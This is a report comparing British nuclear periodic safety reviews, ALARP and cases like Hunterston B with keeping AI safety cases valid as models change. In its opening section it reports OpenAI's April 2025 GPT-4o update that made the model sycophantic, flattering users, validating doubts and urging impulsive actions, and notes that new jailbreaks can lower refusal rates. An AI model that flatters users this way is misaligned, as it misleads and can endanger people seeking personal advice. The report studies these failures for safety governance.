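# Nuclear periodic safety review as a template for re-justifying evolving AI models

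## What a periodic safety review is, and what changes in an AI model

A periodic safety review (PSR) is an operator's comprehensive re-examination of a nuclear facility and the justification for its safety, normally done at least every ten years. The operator checks whether the written justification still describes the plant, compares the plant with current standards and decides which improvements to make. The method suits installations that run for decades. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are becoming interested in similar written justifications for their models, but they may alter or replace a model within weeks.

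### The terms of nuclear review

Engineers call the written justification a safety case. In it, the operator sets out its reasons for concluding that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence behind each one. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges these cases. Its inspectors use ONR's June 2026 guide, *Safety cases*, and look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, an operator might claim that the fuel will retain its radioactive fission products during normal running and foreseeable faults, and support this with calculations, test results and operating records. The operator must also state the case's validity limits, meaning the time period, assumptions and other conditions beyond which it no longer holds.

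A PSR covers that whole case, the condition of the plant, and the organisation that runs it. ONR expects an interval of no more than ten years unless the operator can justify a longer one, so a reactor first fuelled in 2020 would normally have its first review by 2030. Changes to the plant in the meantime go through a separate process, modification control, in which the operator assesses and approves each change before making it.

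In Britain, what the operator must do about a weakness depends on its duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It must keep reducing the risk until the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors judge this using ONR's October 2025 guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. In an example adapted from the guide, an operator whose machinery runs on flammable hydraulic fluid should consider switching to a fluid that does not burn before relying on measures to control a fire.

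A company may refuse a safety measure only if it can show that the sacrifice required, "whether in money, time or trouble", is grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. The Court of Appeal set this test in Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 coal-mining case, as recorded in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. If fitting a backup pump would lengthen a planned reactor shutdown by a week, the operator may count that week's lost profit as a cost, but not the cost of the whole shutdown. It must fit the pump, whether or not it can afford to, unless the total cost far exceeds the safety gained.

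The law gives no figure for "gross". ONR repeats a suggestion that John Locke, a former head of the workplace regulator, made at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. In symbols, an operator could refuse a measure only if

*C* > *k* × *B*,

where *C* is the cost, *B* is the money value of the harm averted (its likelihood multiplied by its size) and *k* is the disproportion factor. Locke proposed a *k* of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. A measure worth £1 million in averted harm to the public could therefore be compulsory at a cost of nearly £10 million if the risk was high. ONR treats such sums as an aid only, and does not accept them as a sufficient argument by themselves.

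The test is under political pressure. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that Britain's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" in 2011, and that a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce has recommended a more proportionate approach. In March 2026, ministers accepted the principle of all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations but will not carry out some of them exactly as proposed, according to Minhinick (2026) in *Building our nuclear nation*. They expect to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to the UK government press release *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. Applying the British method to AI would therefore mean adopting a cost test that Britain is reconsidering.

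Modern standards are the codes and good practice current at the time of a review. ONR expects operators to compare an older facility with them even if they did not exist when it was built. If full modification is not reasonably practicable, the operator should look for part of the improvement, or for newer technology that achieves some of it. A shortfall is a point at which the facility falls below modern standards or legal requirements.

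### Why the nuclear industry reviews plants that already have approval

Safety standards change after a plant is designed. Its materials age, operators elsewhere have accidents and learn from them, and researchers revise their estimates of hazards. All of this can happen without anyone modifying the plant, so modification control alone may never lead anyone to review these changes.

In *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25, 2013), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that plants of any age undergo a periodic safety review (PSR) covering all important aspects of safety, "typically every ten years". An operator can also use a PSR to support a licence renewal or a restart after a long shutdown.

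European law made the customary interval a maximum. Under Article 8c of Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) quotes, member states must require a licence holder to reassess the safety of its installation "systematically and regularly, at least every 10 years". The licence holder must confirm that the installation complies with its current design basis, roughly the conditions it has to withstand. It must also identify further improvements in the light of ageing, operating experience, recent research and developments in international standards. A review can therefore identify improvements to a plant that still meets all the terms of its original licence.

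In the same guide, ONR repeats the IAEA's caution, from its general requirements, that an assessment cannot make anything safe. Safety depends on the assumptions staying valid, on people keeping to the limits derived from them, and on the assessment matching the facility "as it actually is at any point in time".

ONR's standard warning about neglected safety cases comes from aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review and reported in 2009, criticised safety cases that described old aircraft as designed and ignored their age, and others that went unused once written. The Nimrod case was fully accessible only from a single computer terminal at one of the manufacturer's sites, and staff at the aircraft's base did not know that the original case existed. A scheduled review makes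 somebody return to the safety case, but it is not enough by itself, because reviewers can also produce paperwork for its own sake.

### Five ways in which an AI model changes

A safety case for an AI system has the same structure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose systems. The scope matters most for keeping the case up to date. In it, the developer specifies the system and its setting, and lists which changes the existing case covers and which require an updated one. The developer can also set a time limit on the case, such as two years. In one illustrative sketch, the case has a margin for a year's worth of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and another margin for additional training. The developer has to prepare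 a new case once these margins are used up.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers update the safety case after release, either at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. They name nuclear power among the industries that already use safety cases, but the comparison with the ten-yearly PSR is this report's own. They also acknowledge that critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do.

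Before asking how often to review "the model", one has to know what the word refers to. Training leaves a language model with a large set of numerical parameters, its weights, and one fixed set of these is a model version. The product that people use is larger. It includes standing instructions to the model, tools such as web search, and safeguards such as filters on what goes in and comes out. An "evolving AI model" can then mean any of the following:

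- new weights under the same product name
- changed instructions, tools or safeguards around the same weights
- a successor model
- new uses of a model that the developer has left alone
- new knowledge about unchanged weights.

**New weights under the same name.** In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The product was called GPT-4o throughout, and OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

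The update combined several candidate improvements, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The nuclear regulator ONR lists this failure, too little attention to "the cumulative impact of multiple modifications", among the symptoms of a poor safety case.

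In OpenAI's tests before launch, the update did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results, launched the update, and later called that decision wrong. This is OpenAI's own account, published within a week of the withdrawal, but much of it is unfavourable to the company and it specifies who noticed what.

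**Changed instructions, tools or safeguards.** A model's behaviour can also shift noticeably while its weights stay the same. Late on Sunday night of the same weekend, before it began to restore the old weights, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI says that this quickly reduced much of the harm. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised refinements to both training techniques and system prompts. A reviewer who looked only at model versions would see the effects of the training changes but miss those of the prompt changes.

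**A successor model** replaces the reviewed model with a different one. OpenAI gave major launches more scrutiny than updates. It published accounts of its safety testing for major launches, and it reserved its tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, for models that might be at the frontier. How much of the old safety case can carry over to a successor is unsettled. ONR lets the builder of a series of reactors use the previous one as a template for the next, generally without reopening settled ALARP arguments, provided that the risks are low and the builder takes account of lessons learned. That concession depends on repeating a design, but a successor model is a new design, often with new capabilities, so its developer would have to show argument by argument what still applies.

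**New uses.** People may start using a model differently even if its developer hasn't changed it. OpenAI wrote that users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less often even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is only irritating in a spreadsheet task can be dangerous in a conversation about someone's mental health.

**New knowledge.** New knowledge about a model can suddenly invalidate its safety case, even though stored weights do not deteriorate as steel and concrete do. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a new jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. If the safety case assumes a certain refusal rate, a new jailbreak can make that assumption false without any change to the model, so the developer should keep measuring the actual rate after release.

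### When the review ends after the product has changed

Fixed weights, unlike a reactor, do not change during a review, so the findings remain true of the version reviewed. But that version may no longer be in service when the review ends. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. In ONR's illustrative programme for a PSR at a high-hazard site, about three years pass between the operator's completed plan and the regulator's decision, which is enough time for about fifteen updates at OpenAI's pace.

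Nuclear reviewers handle a smaller form of the problem by setting a cut-off date, after which they ignore new standards and information. This works because the plant at the end of the review is still largely the one they examined. An AI reviewer could similarly specify a model version, but the conclusion would apply to the current product only if someone had shown that the later changes did not matter. Old findings can also become relevant again. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, users went back to an earlier version, and any completed review of that version would have applied to the product they were using.

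The GPT-4o episode was a failure of what the nuclear industry would call modification control. It would be unfair to blame periodic review, because a check at fixed intervals could hardly have caught a fault that reached all users on a Friday and was being removed by Monday. But the gap in testing was older than the update. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, yet its launch process included no test for it. If the company had held a review that compared its tests with its own stated standards, it might have recorded that shortfall months earlier.

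An AI model may change within weeks, so whether a review cycle can keep its safety justification valid depends partly on what else is in place between reviews. This report starts with nuclear power, covering the British review in detail and then Hunterston B in Scotland and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a hazard or people's knowledge of it changed between reviews. It then covers France's review of its whole fleet and the American decision not to hold such a review. The AI cases are the safety case for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Risk Reports, the training runs that OpenAI halted, and the laws that require developers to renew a risk assessment. The report then discusses approving changes in advance and updating safety cases continuously, and finally tests whether the review cycle can work given how short a model's life is.

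## Britain's ten-yearly review: scope, timing and ALARP

Licence Condition 15 requires British nuclear operators to hold periodic safety reviews. It is one of 36 standard conditions that ONR attaches to all nuclear site licences, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The operator must make and carry out adequate arrangements for the "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". ONR can insist on approving parts of these arrangements, and can direct an operator to hold a review. It rarely uses these powers, according to *LC 15*, its December 2025 guide for inspectors, and regulates most reviews through the operators' own arrangements.

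The condition is short, so most of the detail comes from ONR's guidance, which is not law. In June 2026, ONR replaced its 2022 technical assessment guide *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (TAG-050) with *Safety cases* (TAG-001). The older guide remains useful because ONR explained its reasoning more fully there.

### What the operator reviews

The operator decides the scope and structure of the review. In TAG-050, ONR expects the operator to share both with inspectors beforehand. ONR also expects the operator to follow international good practice, mainly the IAEA's guide SSG-25, unless it can justify another approach. The IAEA divides nuclear plant safety into 14 "safety factors", which several teams can review in parallel. In TAG-001, ONR lists only ten and attributes them to the same IAEA guide.

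| Area | The IAEA's 14 safety factors | ONR's ten in TAG-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Plant design; actual condition of equipment and structures; equipment qualification; ageing | The same four, with degradation and obsolescence added to ageing |
| Safety analysis | Deterministic safety analysis; probabilistic safety assessment; hazard analysis | Fault analysis |
| Performance and experience | Safety performance; experience from other plants and research | Operational experience |
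| Management | Organisation, management system and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning | Leadership and management for safety; organisation, management system and safety culture; emergency arrangements |
| Environment | Radiological impact on the environment | Radiological impact on the environment |

Equipment qualification is the evidence that a component will still work in the heat, steam or radiation of an accident. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume a particular fault and calculate whether the plant can withstand it. In a probabilistic assessment, they estimate how often combinations of failures would cause harm.

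ONR's list has no separate entry for procedures or for human factors, such as whether staff can complete an emergency task in time. Operators still have to cover both, because ONR expects the review to deal with people and processes as well as the technical state of the plant. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535, a draft revision of SSG-25) also allows other groupings. Its only condition is that the operator must ensure by other means that the review is comprehensive.

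Reviewers cannot do all of this from documents, so ONR suggests that they walk round the facility to check that it matches the safety case. Engineers, safety case specialists and operating staff should work together, and independent reviewers should check their work throughout. The operator has to find out whether the plant can still meet the claims in the safety case. It may rewrite the case afterwards, but the review does not require this.

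The reviewers look at everything that has changed since the last review, including standards and methods of analysis, research findings, modifications, equipment failures, experience at similar plants, and any loss of staff or knowledge. They also check whether the operator carried out the last review's recommendations. ONR expects very strong ALARP arguments for any omission.

New standards and information appear during a review, so in TAG-050 ONR asks the operator to state its cut-off date. In DS535, the IAEA recommends that the operator and the regulator agree this date at the start and also apply it to the documents and performance records that the review teams use. Otherwise one team might assess the plant as it was in January and another as it was in June. Whatever the cut-off date, if a review exposes a major shortfall that compromises safety, ONR expects the operator to act immediately,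 even if the review is not complete.

In the review, the operator must also consider at least the next ten years, and then the rest of the facility's life, including clean-out and decommissioning. A radioactive waste store needs an especially long view, because the operator cannot remove the hazard by switching something off. ONR expects the store's operator to consider how long it would take to build a replacement if the store became unusable.

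At the end of the review, the operator has to judge whether the facility is suitable for safe operation until the next one. Sometimes the operator cannot justify the full ten years. ONR gives the example of plants older than any the industry has direct experience of, where nobody knows enough about how the materials will age. The cracked graphite at Hunterston B, the subject of the next section, raised a similar difficulty. In such cases the operator needs an adequate safety case for the time being, which may be valid for much less than ten years, and a strategy for the remaining years that includes monitoring, research to reduce the uncertainty, and arrangements for a safe and timely shutdown.

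### Why ten years

Licence Condition 15 contains no interval. The ten years come from ONR's guidance, which follows international practice. In TAG-050, ONR considers ten years appropriate because standards, knowledge and the condition of the plant are likely to change within that time. It also considers it likely that:

- modifications accumulate until they may reduce safety or make the safety case hard to use
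- the operator gains experience and learns from it
- the operator changes how it runs the facility, or plans to
- leaders, management structures, staffing levels or the experience of staff change
- the natural surroundings, nearby industry or local population change.

The IAEA's list in DS535 is nearly the same, but adds major events at other installations and new information about hazards that change over time. The IAEA also warns that a longer interval could delay the discovery of important problems and mean that people's direct knowledge from the previous review is lost.

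Both bodies base the ten-year interval on a judgement, informed by international experience, about how much is likely to change at a nuclear plant in a decade, rather than on a calculation. The same reasoning would give a shorter interval for something that changed faster, and ONR already accepts this for nuclear facilities. An operator may bring a review forward because a component is ageing quickly, standards have changed significantly, operators elsewhere have discovered a problem, or the facility is about to change its use, for example from operation to decommissioning.

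Delaying a review is harder. The operator must provide a robust justification in good time. One possible justification is that the reactor will stop generating a few years after the review is due, when the operator would have to write a new safety case anyway. ONR accepts that it may make sense to combine the review with that safety case, depending on how much the plant could deteriorate in the extra time, what interim reviews the operator holds, and how firmly it has committed to the closure timetable. A new safety case can also restart the ten-year period, but only if the operator has covered everything a PSR would.

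Under the fourth paragraph of Licence Condition 15, ONR can direct the operator to carry out a review and report on it, without waiting for the operator's chosen date. ONR can set the deadline, the interval between reviews and the matters to cover, so it could demand a review of a single hazard.

In DS535, the IAEA also considers plants whose operators periodically replace the reactor core, or even a whole power module (a reactor with its associated systems). It recommends that operators review the design, operation and ageing of these parts at intervals justified by the reasons listed above, rather than timing reviews by the replacements. Where a plant has several identical modules, the IAEA prefers a single review of all those in operation, even if some started later and so have their first review early. This is the closest the nuclear guidance comes to an AI product whose developer replaces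 its weights between reviews. The comparison is limited because the IAEA recommends separate reviews for modules of different types, and a new model version may behave quite differently from the last.

### From the plan to the finished work

In both guides, ONR gives an indicative timetable for a typical review. The operator and ONR agree the actual dates.

| Time | Operator | ONR |
|---|---|---|
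| 2 years before submission | Has completed its plan and can provide a timetable | May discuss the scope and its expectations |
| 1 year before | Has identified significant areas for improvement and begun work on them | Warns of problems it anticipates |
| Submission | Submits the review and a progress report on improvements | May begin its own assessment |
| 9 months after | | Gives the operator its findings, if it has made an assessment |
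| 1 year after (the "decision date") | Aims to have finished necessary improvements; confirms its programme for dealing with ONR's findings | Confirms its view of the review and its intentions for the facility |
| 15 to 18 months after | | May publish its assessment |
| 3 years after | Confirms that it has finished all outstanding work, except where ONR has agreed otherwise | May publish a closing report |

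The whole sequence takes five years. According to TAG-050, the next decision date should normally be no more than ten years after the first. On the same timetable, the operator would complete its next plan seven years after the first decision, which is five years after finishing the outstanding work. An operator on a ten-year cycle may therefore spend about half its time on a review or the work that came out of it.

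The IAEA recommends in DS535 that the whole process take no more than three years, and normally less for later reviews, so that the results are timely. This excludes the time needed to make the improvements. ONR's timetable has three years between the completed plan and the decision, so preparing the plan would take the total over the recommended maximum.

ONR, the nuclear regulator, expects the operator to make modifications without waiting for ONR's view of the review. If the review reveals something that significantly compromises safety, the operator may have to halt operations until it has an adequate safety case or has fixed the problem. For less urgent work that the operator cannot reasonably finish by the decision date, ONR normally allows two more years. The operator needs a strong reason to take longer, such as the time required to design and buy new equipment.

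ONR does not always examine the review in detail. Its response can range from no assessment to a detailed study by specialists. In between, it may carry out a light inspection, or the lead inspector may form a view from what they already know of the facility. This saves effort at low-hazard sites, but a completed review does not prove that the regulator has checked it.

If the review is inadequate, ONR can withhold its written confirmation, direct the operator to review again, order specific improvements or, as a last resort, direct it to cease operation. The annual report that ONR's chief inspector published in October 2026 cited "the need for periodic safety review improvements at Sizewell B", England's newest operating reactor, as one sign that the industry needed stronger and more sustained delivery, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for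 stronger leadership* (2026).

### Deciding what to fix

Reviewers record strengths as well as shortfalls. A strength is a point where the plant controls a risk as well as current good practice would. The operator considers both in its overall judgement.

An operator can fall short of good practice without breaking the law. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that a new ONR policy emphasises that "relevant good practice" is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors use it to judge whether an operator has met its broader legal duties. An operator that falls below a modern code must therefore consider improving the plant, but may still be able to show that its risks are ALARP.

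In its guide to Licence Condition 15, ONR expects operators to start by classifying each shortfall by its significance for nuclear safety, quantifying the risk from it, and giving priority to those that contribute most to the overall risk. Where further work is reasonably practicable, the operator needs a programme with clear deadlines and enough people and money to carry it out. Otherwise, the operator has to justify leaving the shortfall.

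Operators also have to consider shortfalls together, since several may have a common cause, such as poor maintenance or ageing. Suppose a review finds an unreliable pump, a faulty alarm and a weak ventilation fan, all of which depend on the same old electrical supply. Each might rank low on its own, but all three could fail in the same emergency, and one new supply might fix them all. ONR's TAG-050 gives upgrades to electrical supplies and fire protection as examples of improvements that help several systems at once. TAG-001, also from ONR, adds that planning the overall programme should not delay obviously beneficial improvements.

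The operator then applies the ALARP test. In TAG-050, ONR gives three arguments that an operator might use for leaving a shortfall:

- The improvement would help only during normal operation, and the plant will have shut down for good before the operator could finish the work.
- It is physically impossible or impracticable to modify the plant to meet the modern standard.
- The cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

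An operator that relies on an early closure must guarantee the date, for example in a letter to ONR. Without a guarantee, it must assume at least ten more years of normal operation, which gives an improvement more time to reduce risk. This prevents an operator from avoiding an upgrade by saying that the plant is about to close, then extending the plant's life and using the same argument again. In either case, the operator must consider the plant's actual condition and how much it could deteriorate before the next review.

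ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles (SAPs) inspectors use to judge safety cases, does not allow an operator to justify an increased risk solely by its short duration. A definite shutdown date can be part of a broader justification, but inspectors should be cautious if an operator repeatedly extends the period because it has not finished the work needed to return the risk to normal.

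Some older plants present a higher risk than ONR would normally tolerate, either because their designers worked to earlier standards or because the plants have deteriorated. In the draft SAPs, ONR sets "basic safety levels" at the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk. For an individual's risk of death from radiation in an accident, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year. Under ALARP, an operator may run a plant above a basic safety level for a time, but only if it can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable. Failing that, ONR should consider shutting the plant down or restricting what it does.

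### What happens between reviews

In SSG-25, the IAEA describes routine reviews of operation and special reviews after major events as "the primary means of ensuring safety". It repeats those words in DS535 and adds that the PSR complements these reviews and does not replace them.

In Britain, the first of these protections is modification control, which operators carry out under Licence Condition 22. The condition also covers experiments on an existing plant and applies to changes that a PSR recommends. If a PSR identifies the need for a new cooling pump, for example, the operator still has to justify the particular pump and control its installation under the condition.

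Judging changes one at a time can miss how their effects add up. In TAG-050, ONR therefore also expects interim reviews, normally every one to three years. At a minimum, the operator considers the number and safety significance of modifications since the last review, organisational changes, operating experience and the overall effect of incidents. ONR allows some flexibility over timing if the operator takes account of the number of changes.

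Suppose that over two years an operator makes six modifications, each adding one manual task for control-room staff in the first minutes of an emergency. Each task may look manageable when engineers assess it under Licence Condition 22. At the interim review, somebody should ask whether the same few people could do all six. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had a comparable fault.

An interim review can lead the operator to update the safety case or bring forward the next PSR. If the operator does not update the case promptly, it may need other ways to keep the case usable, especially where it has made so many changes that the design basis is no longer easy to identify. After an incident, the operator may also need an unscheduled review, which ONR calls an exceptional or reactive review.

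In the PSR, the operator judges the whole facility, including matters that did not arise from any modification. The review will need less work if the operator has kept its safety case up to date through the other processes. Otherwise, the operator has to catch up on years of changes before anyone can compare the plant with modern standards.

Operators can also spread the work of a PSR over the decade by reviewing one topic at a time, at an interval that suits each topic. ONR calls this a continuous review programme. It lets the operator find problems earlier and avoid making many improvements at once. The operator should make each improvement when the need appears rather than save it for the PSR.

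The IAEA accepts that a programme of continuous review can achieve the same outcomes as a ten-yearly review if it has enough scope, frequency, depth and rigour, and does not want to discourage countries that prefer this approach. ONR quotes this view but is stricter. An operator may use the results of continuous review in its PSR, but ONR still expects an adequate PSR every ten years that summarises the programme and sets out the overall state of safety.

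ONR's main reason, given in TAG-050, is that a PSR must demonstrate safety for the next ten years, which individual reviews are unlikely to do on their own. One team might find the pumps satisfactory in year two and another might approve the fire protection in year six, without anyone asking how a fire would affect those pumps in year ten. The disagreement with the IAEA is fairly narrow, because the IAEA also expects any alternative to meet the objectives of a PSR, including a judgement about safety in the years ahead. ONR adds a fixed date by which the operator must have made that judgement.

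### The 2026 reset and the Nimrod criticisms

ONR replaced TAG-050 in June 2026 in response to complaints that British safety cases had become too long and complicated. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce had reported in November 2025 that regulation involved more process than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* announced the new guide as part of an effort to make safety cases practical again. ONR wants operators to use them to run plants safely, not produce them mainly to satisfy the regulator.

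Safety cases grow partly because it is hard to tell when they contain enough evidence. The UK government's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* includes feedback from industry representatives on ALARP and its environmental counterpart, best available techniques (BAT). They found it difficult to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and said this sometimes led to overcautious decisions or demands for further demonstration.

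Haddon-Cave had made many of the same complaints in his 2009 report on the Nimrod, and ONR reproduces them in an appendix to TAG-001. He criticised safety cases that were long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, often to justify a consultant's invoice or to give the report a "thud factor". Authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and spent sums out of proportion to the risks. These criticisms support the reset. Warnings alone seem to achieve little, though, since the taskforce was still reporting excessive volume and complexity 16 years later.

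Haddon-Cave's other criticisms concern the quality of the thinking, which shorter guidance will not necessarily improve. Owners routinely gave the work to outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and did not sufficiently involve the people who flew and maintained it. Authors set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be. Auditors checked the process but not the substance.

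He also endorsed a list of traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", which makes excuses for a system that does not quite work because redesigning it would cost too much. Kelly thought the biggest trap was believing that the aim is to produce a document. Another is a shortage of people who can challenge a safety case, even where there are people who can write one.

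A PSR is open to the same faults, since the company that owns the safety case also leads the review. ONR expects the review to be "wide ranging, open minded and challenging", not just an assertion that existing procedures are safe. The IAEA recommends outside specialists for topics on which staff may struggle to be impartial, such as the organisation's own safety culture. This helps with independence, but Haddon-Cave's experience shows the danger of relying on outsiders who do not know the equipment. In DS535, the IAEA holds the operator responsible for the review however much of the work it contracts out, and expects it to be competent enough to assess the results.

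TAG-001 also replaced TAG-051, ONR's guide to the purpose, scope and content of safety cases. ONR states that it combined the two guides "without any fundamental changes in the standards expected", apart from new advice on the use of AI. Under that advice, operators should be open about where they have used AI in a safety case, for example to draft text or carry out safety analysis, and should make sure the results are fit for purpose.

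However, TAG-001 no longer contains the cut-off date, the interval of one to three years for interim reviews, or the three arguments for leaving a shortfall, which assumed ten more years' operation. Some of this is covered elsewhere: the guide to Licence Condition 15 still provides for short-term reviews, such as annual ones, and TAG-001 refers inspectors to ONR's separate guide for ALARP questions. Still, an operator reading only TAG-001 would find less that commits it to a particular review frequency or argument for leaving a shortfall. ONR's own assessment is that standards remain the same, and on the indicative timetable no review planned after June 2026 could yet have reached a decision.

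The SAPs, which stand above these guides, are still under revision. In September 2025, ONR (2025) planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026. Instead, it held a consultation from 27 July to 18 September and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Other parts of the reform are also behind. Wangmo reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September 2026.

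In the draft, ONR keeps the periodic review and says that operators should actively maintain the safety case throughout the facility's life, review it periodically, and update it to reflect the results of both periodic and interim reviews. The principle refers only to "regular intervals", so the ten-year figure would still come from lower-level guidance.

The IAEA has not finished its revision of SSG-25 either. One of its committees cleared the draft, DS535, for a 120-day review by member states in 2025, according to WNTI's *Chairs report IAEA NSGC 27*, and the available version dates from that stage. ONR still cited the 2013 edition in June 2026. If member states accept the draft as it stands, the IAEA will keep the ten-year interval and the 14 safety factors.

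## Hunterston B and Fukushima Daiichi: when a hazard changes between reviews

A plant's condition, or what people know about the hazards around it, can change long before the next ten-yearly review. At Hunterston B in Scotland, the graphite inside a reactor cracked faster than the operator had predicted, and the reactor stayed shut for more than two years while the operator prepared a new safety case. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the tsunami hazard had not changed, but newer calculations put it far higher than the plant's designers had assumed. The plant kept running, and a tsunami flooded it in March 2011.

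### Why cracked graphite threatens the control rods

The energy company EDF ran Hunterston B's two gas-cooled reactors, numbered 3 and 4. Each core consists of around 3,000 graphite bricks, each 825 mm tall, joined by keys that fit into slots called keyways. The graphite slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue, and its bulk prevents sudden changes in temperature. It also directs the cooling gas and forms the channels through which the fuel and control rods move.

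Years of irradiation make the bricks shrink, creating internal stresses that concentrate at the keyways on the outside of a brick. A crack can start there and run through the brick's full height and thickness. Engineers call this keyway root cracking. They had long expected it late in a reactor's life, according to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the regulator's report on restarting Reactor 3. They first saw such a crack at Hunterston B in August 2014, in one of a small number of bricks known to be prone to shrinkage. In October 2015 they found the first in Reactor 3's ordinary bricks.

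A single cracked brick does little harm, but many cracked bricks could open up and shift, distorting the channels. Each reactor has 81 control rods containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Operators use 37 of them to adjust the power and the rest to shut the reactor down. If an earthquake shook a badly cracked core, the channels might bend so far that the rods could not enter when the operators needed them. EDF therefore had to show that the rods would still go in during an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years.

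Twelve of the rods are more flexible than the others, so they could enter a more distorted core, and they can shut the reactor down without the rest. A separate system can then inject nitrogen to keep it shut down. But EDF based its safety case on all the rods going in, and treated the flexible rods and the nitrogen as extra protection.

### A review accepted in 2017, a limit exceeded in 2018

British inspectors had never treated a successful PSR as permission to operate for a decade. After the previous review of Hunterston B, which covered the period to 2017, ONR's predecessor said an adequate PSR was necessary for ten more years of operation but "in no way sufficient", according to World Nuclear News' *Safety reviews complete for Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B*.

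ONR accepted the next PSR, for Hunterston B and its sister station Hinkley Point B, in February 2017. Both stations had started up in 1976 and were due to close in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy graphite review gets regulatory guidance*. ONR had commissioned 15 assessments on subjects ranging from graphite to human factors, Nuclear Engineering International reports. ONR also accepted a revised safety case for the graphite, which set a limit of 20% cracking in the core and made each reactor's operating period depend on what EDF found at each inspection.

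ONR recommended that EDF define the amount of damage at which a reactor must permanently stop generating, and develop equipment for measuring the control rod channels. EDF had already made what ONR called "reasonably practicable modifications", such as a second, different way to shut the core down. The review had therefore produced physical improvements as well as an assessment, but the graphite still needed much more frequent checks.

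EDF worked with two limits. The upper one, the damage tolerance level, was 700 bricks with cracks running from top to bottom. EDF's analysis showed that a core in that state could still meet every safety requirement. The lower one, the operational allowance, was 350 cracked bricks, and EDF intended to stay below it to keep a safety margin. Within the 350 there were tighter limits on more serious damage. For example, no more than 180 bricks could have two cracks, and no more than 20 singly cracked bricks could have a crack wider than 18 mm.

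In March 2018, thirteen months after ONR accepted the PSR, EDF inspected Reactor 3 and found that it had passed the lower limit. ONR says only that the number of cracks was "in excess of" 350 and "well within" 700. EDF estimates the total with a statistical model, CrackSim, which it updates with inspection results.

EDF's predictions had been wrong because they did not allow for a crack in one brick causing cracks in its neighbours. The limit still took effect because it applied to the total number of cracked bricks, whatever the cause. EDF had set the limit at half the tolerance level, so the company could investigate before the core reached a state that its analysis did not cover.

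EDF described the result more mildly in its *Hunterston B Update* (2018), published that May, which reported that cracks were appearing at "a slightly higher rate than modelled". EDF maintained that Reactor 3 could return to operation from that outage, but said it would keep the reactor offline while it updated the longer-term safety case. ONR's later report attributes the shutdown to the exceeded limit, but on either account EDF did not restart the reactor on the old justification.

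### Restarting for a few months at a time

Reactor 3 stayed shut for about 29 months. EDF applied to restart it through modification control rather than wait for another PSR, and ONR gave permission in August 2020.

EDF's new argument had three steps. It predicted, with high confidence, the worst state the core could reach by the end of the proposed period. It then showed that the core could tolerate more damage than that. Finally, it showed that the margin between the predicted and tolerable damage was large enough. ONR's inspectors tested each step, and several of their questions led to new work.

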